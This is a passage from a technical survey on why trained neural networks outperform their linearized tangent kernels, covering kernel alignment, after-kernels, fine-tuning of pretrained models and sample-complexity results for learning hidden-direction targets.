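Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, work with a case simple enough to solve. The network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and it is infinitely wide under the mean-field scaling, so it learns features. The inputs have $D$ independent random entries, and the target is $g(x)=\beta\cdot x/\sqrt D$ for some direction $\beta$ of length $\sqrt D$. Before training, the kernel of the hidden activations is $x\cdot x'$, up to a constant, and treats all input directions alike. (This kernel is the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the output weights.)

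Each gradient step changes a hidden unit's activation on $x$ by a sum over the training examples. Each term multiplies the current error on that example by its similarity to $x$ and by the unit's output weight. With plenty of data, the sum points along $\beta$ for every unit. Units with a positive output weight move one way along $\beta$ and units with a negative one move the other way. When the kernel multiplies a unit's activations on two inputs, the sign cancels, so the changes in all units add up. With unlimited training data, the kernel ends up as

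$$K(x,x')=x\cdot x'+\frac{\chi}{D}(\beta\cdot x)(\beta\cdot x'),\qquad \chi=\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}-1.$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of feature learning and corresponds to $1/(\alpha\sqrt h)$, where $\alpha$ is the output scale and $h$ is the width. In the lazy limit, $\gamma$ and $\chi$ are both zero. The new term makes two inputs more similar if their targets have the same sign and less similar if they have opposite signs.

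With $\gamma=10$ and $D=100$, $\chi$ is about 9. The eigenvalue along the target rises from 1 to about 10, while the other 99 eigenvalues stay at 1. The target's squared norm falls tenfold, but $\mathbb E[K(x,x)]$ only rises from 100 to 109. The product of the two inside the square root of the bound therefore falls by a factor of about nine, which lowers the bound as much as using nine times as many examples would.

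Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a similar pattern in an ordinary network, LeNet, which they trained to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. The share of the vector of 10,000 training labels that lay along the top 50 eigenvectors of the tangent kernel matrix grew substantially during training.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then trained a LeNet to predict the 500th eigenfunction of its own initial kernel. They measured the kernel's alignment with each of the first 1,000 eigenfunctions before and after 100 passes through the data. Alignment with the 500th rose far more than alignment with any other. The other alignments also grew, because the gradients became longer overall, but these alignments changed little relative to one another. The researchers describe this as a rotation mostly along a single axis, which fits the single extra term in the linear model.

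A kernel that aligns with the labels should favour patterns that many examples share. *Lazy vs hasty* (George, Lajoie and Baratin, 2022) tested a related prediction by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random labels on 15% of the images. It compared an ordinary run with a "lazy" run, in which an output scale of 100 kept the network close to its linearization. Both runs first learned the correctly labelled images while their loss on the mislabelled ones rose. The lazy run began to memorize the wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled images had fallen to 1.5, whereas the ordinary run began when that loss had fallen to 1.25. The ordinary run also reached a lower test loss.

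These figures come from one pair of runs, but George and colleagues saw the same bias toward easy examples when they ranked images by how often other models classified them correctly. One plausible reason is that consistent labels push the kernel in a common direction, which speeds up learning in that direction, while the effects of random labels mostly cancel out.

### Linearizing a partly trained network

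If training improves the kernel, a linearization around later weights should do better than one around the random initial weights. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* tests this with ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The network first trains normally for some number of epochs. Training then continues on its linearization around the weights reached at that point.

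Linearizing after only three or four epochs cut the error at least threefold compared with linearizing at the start. Linearizing after 30 to 90 epochs essentially matched normal training for all 200 epochs. In each case, linearized training stopped at its best test error, which slightly favors the linearized model.

The large learning rates used in ordinary training could explain some of the early difference. To test this, a control run switched to a very low learning rate instead of linearizing the network. It still beat the linearized model, but only when the switch came in the first few epochs. This suggests that small steps alone do not make a network behave like its linearization that early in training, even around partly trained weights.

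The same few epochs also affected where training ended. When two copies of the network continued from the same weights with different random batches, they ended in separate regions of low error if they split early. If they split after two or three epochs, the error stayed low along a straight line between their final weights.

These results show that a network becomes easier to linearize as it trains, but they don't isolate the kernel's effect, because the linearization after 30 epochs includes the function the network has already learned and only adds a correction to it. A linearization around the final weights would match the finished network before any further training, whatever its kernel. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran leave the learned function out of their own tests for this reason.

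### Refitting from zero with the after-kernel

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran took the gradients of a fully trained network at its final weights, discarded the network's predictions, and ran a new regression from zero with those gradients as fixed features. The kernel defined by these features is called the after-kernel. Any advantage it has over the initial kernel must come from how the gradients changed during training.

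In one experiment, a small convolutional network was trained on $n$ dog and horse images from CIFAR-5m, and its after-kernel (the tangent kernel at the end of training) was then fitted to the same images. The after-kernel's test error was close to the network's over the whole range of $n$. This also held when the after-kernel was fitted to $n$ fresh images, so its performance cannot be due only to memorizing the labels of the network's training images. Geiger and colleagues had earlier found that kernel regression with the after-kernel gives essentially the same test error as the network.

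The after-kernel thus accounts for the network's accuracy in these experiments, at least when the number of examples matches. Theory partly explains why. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how the predictions of a network at a local minimum of the squared loss plus weight decay respond to a small change in one training label. The response depends on the network's gradients at the trained weights and on the curvature of the loss there. When the training errors are small, this curvature is close to what the gradients alone would give, so near the minimum the network responds almost as kernel regression with its after-kernel would.

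Their bound on the difference between test and training error has order $\sqrt{d/n}$ when the training loss stays bounded, where $d$ is an effective dimension. If the model is linear in its weights, $d$ equals

$$\sum_j\left(\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+r}\right)^2,$$

where $r$ is the strength of weight decay and $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the gradients' covariance matrix. With $r=0.01$, an eigenvalue of 1 adds 0.98 to the sum and an eigenvalue of 0.0001 adds about 0.0001, so $d$ roughly counts the directions with large eigenvalues. Earlier tangent-kernel theory computed this number from the random starting weights. Kharel and colleagues compute it from the trained ones, and their experiments show the gradient features becoming more compressible with training.

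The test error is measured with new noisy labels on the same inputs, which is an easier test than predicting on new images. The bound also covers only the gap between training and test error, so it is informative about accuracy only if the training error is low. A kernel with few large eigenvalues can reach low training error only if the labels lie mostly along the corresponding eigenvectors.

### Why one after-kernel is not enough

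A simple explanation would be that training finds a single good kernel, after which further data only serves to weight its features. To test this, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran froze the after-kernels of networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images and measured how the test error fell as they fitted each kernel to increasing amounts of data. They summarized each curve with its learning-curve exponent $\beta$.

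| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Error remaining after a tenfold increase in examples |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 49% |
| Kernel at the random start | 0.185 | 65% |
| After-kernel from 16,000 images | 0.103 | 79% |
| After-kernel from 64,000 images | 0.097 | 80% |

The after-kernels improve even more slowly with new data than the random initial kernel does, because they already carry information from thousands of labelled images. Their error is therefore low even with few examples to fit, and additional examples have less error to remove. The kernel from 64,000 images was more accurate than the one from 16,000, despite its slightly lower exponent. Both improved more slowly with new data than a network that continues to change its features.

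Another experiment held the fitting set at 500 images and varied only the number of images used to learn the kernel. The error kept falling as that number rose to about a million, so even for a task as simple as telling dogs from horses, more data was still improving the kernel.

### Whether the kernel stops improving after the first epochs

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* describes a rapid early phase followed by a slow one. It measures the change between two kernel matrices as

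$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf K\mathbf K')}{\|\mathbf K\|\,\|\mathbf K'\|},$$

which is zero if one matrix is a multiple of the other. The kernel moved quickly for the first two or three epochs and then at a low, roughly constant speed. The same happened with a constant learning rate, so the usual reductions of the learning rate late in training did not cause the slowdown.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran dispute that this marks a change of phase. They extracted the kernel at many points during training, fitted each version to the full training set of 64,000 images, and plotted its test error against training time on log-log axes. For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the kernel hardly improved, and the network behaved much like its initial kernel. After that, the kernel's test error fell along a nearly straight line until they stopped measuring at 32 epochs, when the network's training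 error dropped below 5%.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of axes. If the error falls as $t^{-0.3}$, it halves between batch 100 and batch 1,000 and halves again between batch 1,000 and batch 10,000. On a plot with linear axes, the second halving takes ten times as long and looks like a plateau. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran say their results are compatible with the earlier measurements. The two studies also measure different quantities. One measures how the kernel matrix changes, and the other measures the accuracy the kernel can reach. Accuracy is more relevant to the linearization gap, and a kernel taken after ten epochs still had a worse exponent than the network.

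### Pretrained models

Fine-tuning a pretrained model resembles linearizing a network late in training, except that the features come from a different and usually much larger dataset. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give a reason to expect the linear approximation to work well for fine-tuning. In a linearized network, the kernel norm of the learned function equals the distance the weights move. If the new task has a small norm in the pretrained model's kernel, the weights need to move only a little, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances.

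Lauditi and colleagues calculate how much this helps in their linear model. After pretraining on one target, they freeze the kernel and use it to learn a second one. Let $\nu<1$ be the number of new examples divided by the input dimension, and let $\rho$ be the overlap between the two target directions, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. With unlimited pretraining data, their formula for the test loss on the second task simplifies to

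$$(1-\nu)\left[1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+\chi\nu)^2}\right)\right].$$

A randomly initialized model has a loss of $1-\nu$, which is 0.80 for $\nu=0.2$. With $\chi=9$, pretraining leaves the loss at 0.80 if the tasks are unrelated, but lowers it to 0.63 if their overlap is 0.5 and to 0.10 if they are identical.

Whether pretraining helps on a second task depends on the amount of pretraining data. With too little, the kernel adapts partly to noise, and the network can do worse on the second task than if it had started from random weights. Lauditi and colleagues also saw both outcomes on image datasets. When pretraining data were scarce, letting the features change again on the second task often worked better than keeping them frozen.

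In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning a language model can stay near the linearization without losing accuracy. They trained small low-rank additions to some of the weight matrices of RoBERTa-base, a text model with 125 million weights, while leaving the original weights fixed. A penalty discouraged the trained weights from moving far from their pretrained starting point. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and classifying the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2).

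| Task | Penalty strength | Distance moved by the weights | Output difference from the linearization | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0 |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

Moderate penalties barely reduce accuracy, so a good solution for these tasks seems to exist close to the pretrained weights. The evidence that the model became linear is weaker. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 cut the distance moved by a factor of more than seven but the output difference by only 18%, and a weaker penalty made the output difference larger than with no penalty. The accuracies are also for the nonlinear model, so they do not give the linearization gap, which requires the linearized model's accuracy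 too.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel's condition number at the pretrained weights, using only 32 examples per task. When they trained the same three layers on four tasks, accuracy was higher where the condition number was lower, ranging from 73.3% on CoLA (condition number 2,320) to 89.5% on film reviews (9.6). Within the film-review task, though, the condition number ranged from 9.6 to 5,899 depending on which weights they trained, while accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points. The condition number does not depend on the labels, so it cannot measure alignment with the task. It may reflect some other difference between the four datasets.

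In one earlier study, linearized models beat their nonlinear counterparts at fine-tuning, and in another, fine-tuning did not always behave linearly. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) adds evidence from task arithmetic, which adds up the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs to get one model that can do several tasks. Such sums would work automatically if fine-tuning were linear and the tasks did not interfere. Favero concludes that linear fine-tuning is not why task arithmetic works in large pretrained models. He also finds that linearizing the models improves task arithmetic, which would not happen if ordinary fine-tuning were already linear.

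The linear approximation is therefore more useful after pretraining than at a random initialization, but it is not exact. It may be more accurate for larger models, since each weight needs to move less. The experiments on RoBERTa-base cannot test this because they use only one small model size.

### Strength and usefulness of learned features

Göring and colleagues object that most measures of feature learning record how much a network's representation changes, not whether the change helps. They call the amount of change strength and its benefit quality, and they measure quality as the kernel's test error minus the network's. One of their measures of strength is the change in the kernel between the start and end of training, computed much like the formula above but on centred kernel matrices.

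One test compares networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on the same inputs with shuffled labels. Shuffled labels contain nothing that helps on new inputs, so a measure of useful feature learning should differ between the two. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the change in the kernel did not distinguish them. The network did not clearly outperform its kernel in this experiment, so the kernel changed without much benefit even with correct labels.

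The second task used inputs of 30 entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and a target made of products of a few entries. With more than about 1,000 examples, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than its kernel's. From about 3,000 examples, the kernel changed more with correct labels than with shuffled ones. But this difference disappeared when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, even though the test error hardly changed.

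A network whose kernel stayed exactly fixed would make the same predictions as its linearization, and its error on this task would be far higher. The rescaled network kept its low error, so its kernel must have changed in some way that mattered. The experiment gives reason to doubt that the size of the kernel's change is a good guide to accuracy.

This result is also surprising because George and colleagues used the same output scale of 100 to keep their network lazy. The optimizer may explain the difference. George and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent and reduced the learning rate to match the output scale, while Göring and colleagues used AdamW, an adaptive optimizer with which a larger output scale does not necessarily make the weights move less.

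Geiger and colleagues describe another way a kernel can change without becoming more useful. When the output scale is very small, the weights have to grow until the output is large enough to fit the labels, and the kernel grows with them. As the output scale fell in their networks, the relative change in the kernel rose roughly as $(\alpha\sqrt h)^{-1.3}$. This kind of uniform growth does not change the error bound.

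As a second measure, Göring and colleagues counted how many eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer's kernel are needed to reproduce 95% of the trained network's output. A small number means that the network has concentrated on a few features. This measure also did not separate correct labels from shuffled ones. The mechanism in the linear model would suggest this result, because gradient descent turns the kernel toward whatever labels it receives. The alignment that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tracked on 10,000 training labels could therefore rise for random labels as well.

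### Alignment with the true target

Göring and colleagues got different results when they compared the kernel with the true target instead of the function that the network learned. On the same products task, the overlap between the last layer's leading eigenfunctions and the true target closely followed the test error as the training set grew. The target's overlap with the initial kernel also correctly predicted how well the kernel would do on each task. This overlap was high for CIFAR-10, where the kernel kept up with the network until about 10,000 examples, and low for the products task, where the kernel failed.

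Alignment tracks accuracy, provided it is measured against the function that generates new labels. The test with fresh images by Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran is good evidence because its labels had played no part in shaping the after-kernel. Alignment with the training labels is not enough by itself. On the eigenfunction tasks of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the after-kernel fitted the training data much faster than the initial kernel but had much lower test accuracy.

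Kernel alignment only partly explains why a network beats its linearization. Anyone who knows the true target well enough to measure the kernel's alignment with it could measure the test error almost as easily. Alignment attributes the improvement to the kernel, but it doesn't explain why the labels of a finite training set changed the kernel in a way that also helps on new inputs. In the linear model, this depends on the number of examples. The kernel turns toward $\beta$ when there are enough examples for errors in the estimated direction to average out, but otherwise it turns partly toward chance patterns in the sample.

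## Learned features and the number of examples needed

In the linear model of Lauditi and colleagues, training strengthened the kernel along the target's direction, which had about the same effect as using nine times as many examples. Learning features can reduce the number of examples needed by far more when the target is nonlinear. If the labels depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input, a fixed kernel has to use its examples to fit functions of every direction, while a network that changes its features can first find the few that matter. Theorists have calculated how many examples each approach needs on artificial tasks, but it is less clear how far their results apply to photographs.

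### What a fixed kernel learns from n examples

Let $d$ be the number of input coordinates, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph (32×32 pixels in three colours). A kernel is rotation-invariant if applying the same rotation to both inputs leaves its value unchanged. When all inputs have the same norm, such a kernel can be written as $K(x,x')=q(x\cdot x'/d)$ for some function $q$. The infinite-width tangent kernel of a fully connected network has this form at any depth if the initial weights are independent Gaussian draws.

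Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved how much such a kernel can learn when $d$ is large and the inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, so that each coordinate has variance 1. If the number of examples $n$ is well inside the range from $d^k$ to $d^{k+1}$, kernel ridge regression learns only the best polynomial approximation of degree $k$ to the target, and its test error is the squared size of the part that polynomials of degree $k$ cannot fit. This requires $q$ to have positive derivatives at zero up to order $k$ and the ridge penalty to be small, possibly almost zero. No other choice of coefficients $c_i$ in $\sum_i c_iK(x,x_i)$ does better, even one made with full knowledge of the target.

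The limit comes from symmetry. A rotation-invariant kernel has the same eigenvalue for all functions of a given degree, once the part that lower degrees can reproduce is removed from each function. For $d=100$ there are 100 independent functions of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3. The eigenvalue for degree $k$ is about $1/d^k$, so a target of degree 3 has a squared kernel norm of about $d^3$. The error bound for kernel regression depends on this norm divided by $n$, so about $d^3$ examples are enough, and the theorem shows that far fewer would be insufficient.

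Take $d=100$ and the cubic target $x_1^3$. It is the sum of a linear part, $3x_1$, and a purely cubic part, $x_1^3-3x_1$, which have variances of about 9 and 6. With 1,000 examples, which is between $d=100$ and $d^2=10{,}000$, the kernel learns the linear part and leaves 6/15, or 40%, of the variance unexplained. With 20,000 examples it can learn quadratic functions too, but this target has no quadratic part, so the error stays near 40%. If the target is $x_1^3-3x_1$ alone, the kernel does no better than always predicting zero until $n$ approaches $d^3$, or a million. (At $d=100$ the improvement would be gradual and would start somewhat earlier, since there are 171,600 cubic functions to tell apart and not a million.)

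A finite linearized network also needs enough width. With unlimited data, a two-layer network linearized in its first-layer weights fits polynomials of degree up to $k+1$ if its width is between $d^k$ and $d^{k+1}$. Fitting $x_1^3-3x_1$ with $d=100$ therefore takes more than about 10,000 neurons, however many examples there are. In simulations with 30 and 50 input coordinates, linearized networks did no better than a constant prediction on the sum of $x_i^3-3x_i$ over all coordinates. Ghorbani and colleagues got a much lower error with an ordinary network by setting its first-layer weights by hand, using their knowledge of the target. This shows that an ordinary network can represent the target, but not that training would find the right weights.

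### Targets with a few hidden directions

Anyone who knew that only $x_1$ mattered could fit $x_1^3$ with a handful of examples, because a cubic in one variable has just four coefficients. Three kinds of target have this hidden simplicity:

- A single-index function depends on one direction $u$ of the input, so $g(x)=s(u\cdot x)$. A single neuron is an example.
- A multi-index function depends on $r$ directions, $g(x)=s(u_1\cdot x,\dots,u_r\cdot x)$, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$.
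- A staircase function is a sum of products of inputs that are each $+1$ or $-1$, where every product adds one variable to the one before, as in $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$. In a merged staircase, each product may add at most one variable that has not appeared in any earlier product.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, studied polynomials of degree $p$ that depend on only $r$ hidden directions of a $d$-dimensional input, with independent Gaussian inputs. A kernel method needs about $d^p$ examples to learn these polynomials. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained by a form of gradient descent needs about $d^2r+dr^p$. The first term is the number of examples needed to find the directions, and the second is the number needed to fit a polynomial in them. The network's width only has to be about $r^p$, regardless of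 $d$.

The table compares the two approaches for $d=100$, with constants and most logarithms ignored.

| Target | Rotation-invariant kernel | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | error stays above zero for any fixed power of $d$ | $d\log d\approx 460$ |
| Degree 3, one direction | $d^3$ = 1 million | $d^2+d$ = 10,100 |
| Degree 5, two directions | $d^5$ = 10 billion | $2d^2+32d$ = 23,200 |
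| Staircase with three variables | about $d^3$ = 1 million | proportional to $d$ |

The first row is a result that Ghorbani and colleagues cite for a network that already has the target's form, a single neuron of the same type. A kernel fails there because a typical neuron's nonlinear function has parts of every degree. The network counts in the two middle rows hold only if the polynomial has a large enough quadratic part, a requirement that comes from the training process. For staircases, Damian and colleagues cite concurrent work in which the merged staircase property is the condition for learning from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

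### How one large gradient step finds the direction

Damian and colleagues separate the search for directions from the fitting, which makes the process easy to follow. Their network is $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x+b_j)$, with $a_j=\pm1$, biases $b_j$ of zero, and random first-layer weights $w_j$ of length about 1. They pair up the neurons so that the starting output is exactly zero. Training then has three stages:

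1. Estimate the constant and linear parts of the labels and subtract them.
2. Take one gradient step on the first-layer weights, with a learning rate of about $\sqrt d$. The weight decay in this step is strong enough to cancel the old weights, so each new $w_j$ is just the negative gradient times the learning rate.
3. Draw new random biases and train only the output weights.

Since the output starts at zero, the negative gradient for neuron $j$ is proportional to

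$$a_j\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i\,\mathbf 1[w_j\cdot x_i>0],$$

which is an average of the inputs that activate the neuron, weighted by their labels. With Gaussian inputs and many examples, the average comes close to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,Hw_j,\qquad H=\mathbb E\big[\nabla^2 g(x)\big].$$

$H$ is the matrix of the target's second derivatives, averaged over inputs. The target changes only along the hidden directions, so multiplying $w_j$ by $H$ removes the part of $w_j$ outside them. The new weights point in the hidden directions even though the old ones were random.

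With finite data, the gradient also has sampling error. A random $w_j$ of length 1 overlaps a given hidden direction by only about $1/\sqrt d$, so the useful part of the gradient has about that size. The sampling error is around $1/\sqrt n$ in each of $d$ coordinates, so its norm is around $\sqrt{d/n}$. The useful part is larger once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$, which gives the first term in the sample count.

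For example, let the target be $(x_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$ with $d=100$. Before the step, a typical $w_j$ has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the hidden direction. By this calculation, the similarity after the step is about 0.25 with 1,000 examples, 0.63 with 10,000 and 0.93 with 100,000. With 100,000 examples, each neuron responds almost entirely to $x_1$, and the new random biases spread the neurons' switching points along that axis. The last stage only has to choose the neurons' heights to fit a function of one variable.

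The first layer remains useful afterwards. Damian and colleagues proved that learning a second polynomial in the same directions takes only about $r^p$ new examples, independent of $d$, if one retrains just the output weights.

Without stage 1, a linear part would dominate the gradient, because it contributes a vector of order 1, compared with $1/\sqrt d$ for the quadratic part. The linear part's vector is the same for all neurons up to the factor $a_j$, so with several hidden directions, all neurons would line up along one of them or one mixture of them.

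Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed the first gradient step when the number of examples, the input dimension and the width all grow in proportion. In this regime a rotation-invariant kernel can learn only linear functions. They showed that the step adds nearly the same vector to every neuron, scaled by its output weight, and that this vector aligns with the linear part of the target. Moving every neuron along nearly the same direction is an advantage when the target has a single hidden direction. They then fitted new output weights by ridge regression on fresh examples.

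The result depended on the size of the step. With a learning rate that stays constant as the width $h$ grows, the new features beat the random ones but not the best linear model. With a rate that grows as $\sqrt h$, as in the maximal update parametrization, they beat the limit for kernels on some targets. The step size matters because neuron $j$'s activation after the step is $\varphi(w_j\cdot x+c\,a_j\,u\cdot x)$, where $c$ is the step size. If $c$ is small, $\varphi$ is nearly linear in the added term, which then contributes only a linear function of $u\cdot x$. If $c$ is large, the added term moves neurons with different $a_j$ to different parts of the curve of $\varphi$, and the output layer can combine them into nonlinear functions of $u\cdot x$.

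### Targets on which the advantage disappears

The cubic $x_1^3-3x_1$ is hard for both the kernel and a single gradient step. Its second derivative, $6x_1$, averages to zero, so $H=0$ and the leading part of the gradient contains no information about the hidden direction. The next part is at most of order $1/d$. Setting that equal to the sampling error $\sqrt{d/n}$ gives $n\approx d^3$, the same as for the kernel. Further training may still find the direction, but Ba and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent can search for a long time on such targets before its weights begin to align.

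Damian and colleagues argue that the condition on $H$ is necessary. If $H$ vanishes along some hidden direction, gradient methods need at least about $d^{p/2}$ examples to learn some polynomials of degree $p$ in a single direction. With $d=100$ and $p=8$, that is 100 million examples, compared with about 10,000 when the condition holds. The argument is heuristic because it treats random sampling error as if an adversary had chosen it. Even under this lower bound, networks could need far fewer examples than kernels, which need $d^8$.

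Lower-degree parts of the target can also limit what the hidden neurons learn. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) extends the analysis to a single gradient step on about $d^k$ examples. For $k>1$, the neurons cannot fully specialize if the target has parts of degree below $k$, unless one removes those parts first, as Damian and colleagues do with the linear part.

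The network also has no advantage over its linearization when the target has no hidden structure. A general polynomial of degree $p$ in $d$ variables has on the order of $d^p$ coefficients, and any method needs about that many examples to estimate them. For a linear target, the kernel needs only slightly more than $d$ examples. Width can also close the gap. For one simple quadratic target, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues proved in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* that the gap can be unbounded when the network has fewer neurons than input coordinates, but with more neurons both the network and its linearization reach zero error. On some smooth targets, the fixed kernel performs better than the network.

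### Inputs that already favour the right directions

All these results assume inputs that vary equally in every direction, but photographs do not. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so most of the variation between images is in coarse, low-frequency patterns, and the label depends mostly on those patterns too.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, built a model with this property. The target depends on $d_0$ of the $d$ input directions, and the inputs have $s^2$ times as much variance along those directions as along the rest. They proved that a rotation-invariant kernel then behaves as if the input had only

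$$d_{\text{eff}}=\max(d_0,\;d/s^2)$$

dimensions, so learning a polynomial of degree $k$ takes about $d_{\text{eff}}^{\,k}$ examples. Their simulations used $d=1{,}024$, $d_0=16$ and a target of degree 4.

| Variance ratio $s^2$ | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 4, $d_{\text{eff}}^{\,4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 8 | 128 | about 270 million |
| 64 | 16 | about 66,000 |

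At a ratio of 64, the kernel does as well as it would if the 16 relevant directions were known in advance, so a network has much less to gain from finding them. In simulations by Ghorbani and colleagues, the kernel's error curves for different ratios nearly coincided when plotted against $\log n/\log d_{\text{eff}}$, as the formula predicts. The network's error was much lower and less sensitive to the ratio, but it also rose as the ratio fell, and their theory does not explain this rise.

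The idea was then tested on images by changing the inputs. On unaltered Fashion-MNIST, a two-layer network of 4,096 neurons, its linearized versions and the corresponding kernels were about equally accurate. Adding noise to the high-frequency part of all training and test images makes the inputs vary more equally in all directions. As the noise grew, the kernels lost accuracy quickly, while the network lost much less.

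A second experiment replaced the low frequencies of each image with random noise of the same mean and covariance, which removes the label's dependence on them. Again the kernels and networks started out about equal, but the kernels deteriorated much faster. This happened with fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. These experiments are good evidence that the hidden-direction mechanism can operate on images, but they do not show that it causes the gap on unaltered images, where these comparisons found little difference between kernels and networks.

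### Measured learning curves

A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples, so it can show whether the network's advantage over its kernel grows with data. In the experiments of Göring and colleagues, the network began to clearly outperform its kernel at about 1,000 examples on multi-index functions and on the products task, whose targets are merged staircases, and at about 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

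The synthetic curves closely match the shape the theory predicts, with a long stretch where the two models learn about the same amount and then a sudden separation. The position of the separation is a weaker test. The staircase inputs had $d = 30$ coordinates, so 1,000 examples is both about $33d$ and close to $d^2$, and a single curve cannot distinguish a threshold proportional to $d$ from one proportional to $d^2$. The 10,000 figure for images is not universal. In the experiments of Atanasov and colleagues on separating animals from vehicles, lazier residual networks already had higher error at 512 images.

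Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran instead measured the slope of the curves by the exponent $\beta$ in $n^{-\beta}$. On the dog and horse task, they compared a network with 64 channels in its first layer to its empirical and infinite-width kernels, stopping each model at its lowest test error.

| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Tenfold data divides error by | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical kernel at the start | 0.185 | 1.53 | about 42 times as much |
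| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 1.63 | about 26 times as much |
| Network | 0.307 | 2.03 | about 10 times as much |

The ratio of the kernel's error to the network's therefore grows with data. Suppose the network and the infinite-width kernel both had an error of 20% at 1,000 examples. The network's error would fall to 4.9% at 100,000 examples and 2.4% at a million, while the kernel's would fall to 7.5% and 4.6%. A disadvantage that multiplied the kernel's error by the same factor at every size could not explain this pattern, because it would shift the kernel's log-log learning curve without changing its slope.

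The network's exponent stayed above the infinite-width kernel's when the training setup changed. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Full-batch training gave 0.294, training without momentum 0.310, and training to convergence 0.292, while the kernel's exponent stayed between 0.213 and 0.219. Tripling the learning rate raised the network's exponent to 0.333, and cutting the rate tenfold lowered the exponent to 0.262. This trend would be expected if feature learning is responsible for the network's advantage, because larger steps move the weights further from the lazy regime.

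Two earlier studies, by Paccolat and colleagues and by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, also found better exponents for networks than for empirical kernels. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran note that neither study included the infinite-width kernel, so the kernels' finite width might have caused the difference. Their own comparison rules this out for the dog and horse task. After-kernels did not match the networks either, since their exponents were even lower.

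The exponents still come from a limited range of training-set sizes, and the curves may not stay straight beyond it. For a network of fixed width, random variation between initializations should eventually flatten the curve.

### From sharp thresholds to smooth curves

The theory for synthetic tasks predicts thresholds in the number of examples, while error in the image experiments falls gradually as a power law. The two results could be consistent if the target has many hidden directions of unequal importance, because a network would learn them one after another and the separate drops in error would blend into a smooth curve.

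Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, worked this out for a target generated by a "teacher" network with one hidden layer. The teacher has $k$ neurons, a number proportional to $d$, and each neuron's input weights define one hidden direction. The output weight of the $i$-th neuron, $v_i$, falls as $i^{-b}$. They calculated what an ideal learner could achieve if it knew everything about the teacher except its first-layer weights. Direction $i$ is learnable only if

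$$\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}$$

exceeds a fixed threshold, where $\Delta$ is the variance of the label noise and $\varepsilon$ is the test error. Below the threshold no method can recover any of the direction, and at the threshold the ideal learner's estimate jumps to a substantial overlap with it.

For $b>\tfrac12$, the number of learnable directions grows as $(n/d)^{1/(2b)}$, and the error is roughly that number times $d/n$. The error therefore falls as $n^{-(1-1/(2b))}$ until all $k$ directions are learnable, and as $1/n$ after that. With $b=1$, $k=100$, $d=200$ and constants set to 1, 10 directions are learnable with 20,000 examples and all 100 with 2 million. This hundredfold increase in data cuts the error tenfold, which matches the predicted $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

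Nguyen and Barbier also trained "student" networks on the same data with Adam, an adaptive optimizer. Students with about as many neurons as there were learnable directions matched the ideal exponents. Wider students did worse because their extra neurons fitted noise along directions that were not yet learnable from the data. So a network that learns features can still lose accuracy if it is too wide for its data.

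The derivation uses heuristic methods from statistical physics, which the simulations support, and it covers activation functions with no quadratic part, such as tanh. The exponent of 0.307 measured for dogs and horses would correspond to $b\approx0.72$. This is weak evidence for the formula, since any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of $b$. The formula also describes squared error on Gaussian inputs, while the measured exponent describes classification error on photographs.

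### How well the account fits images

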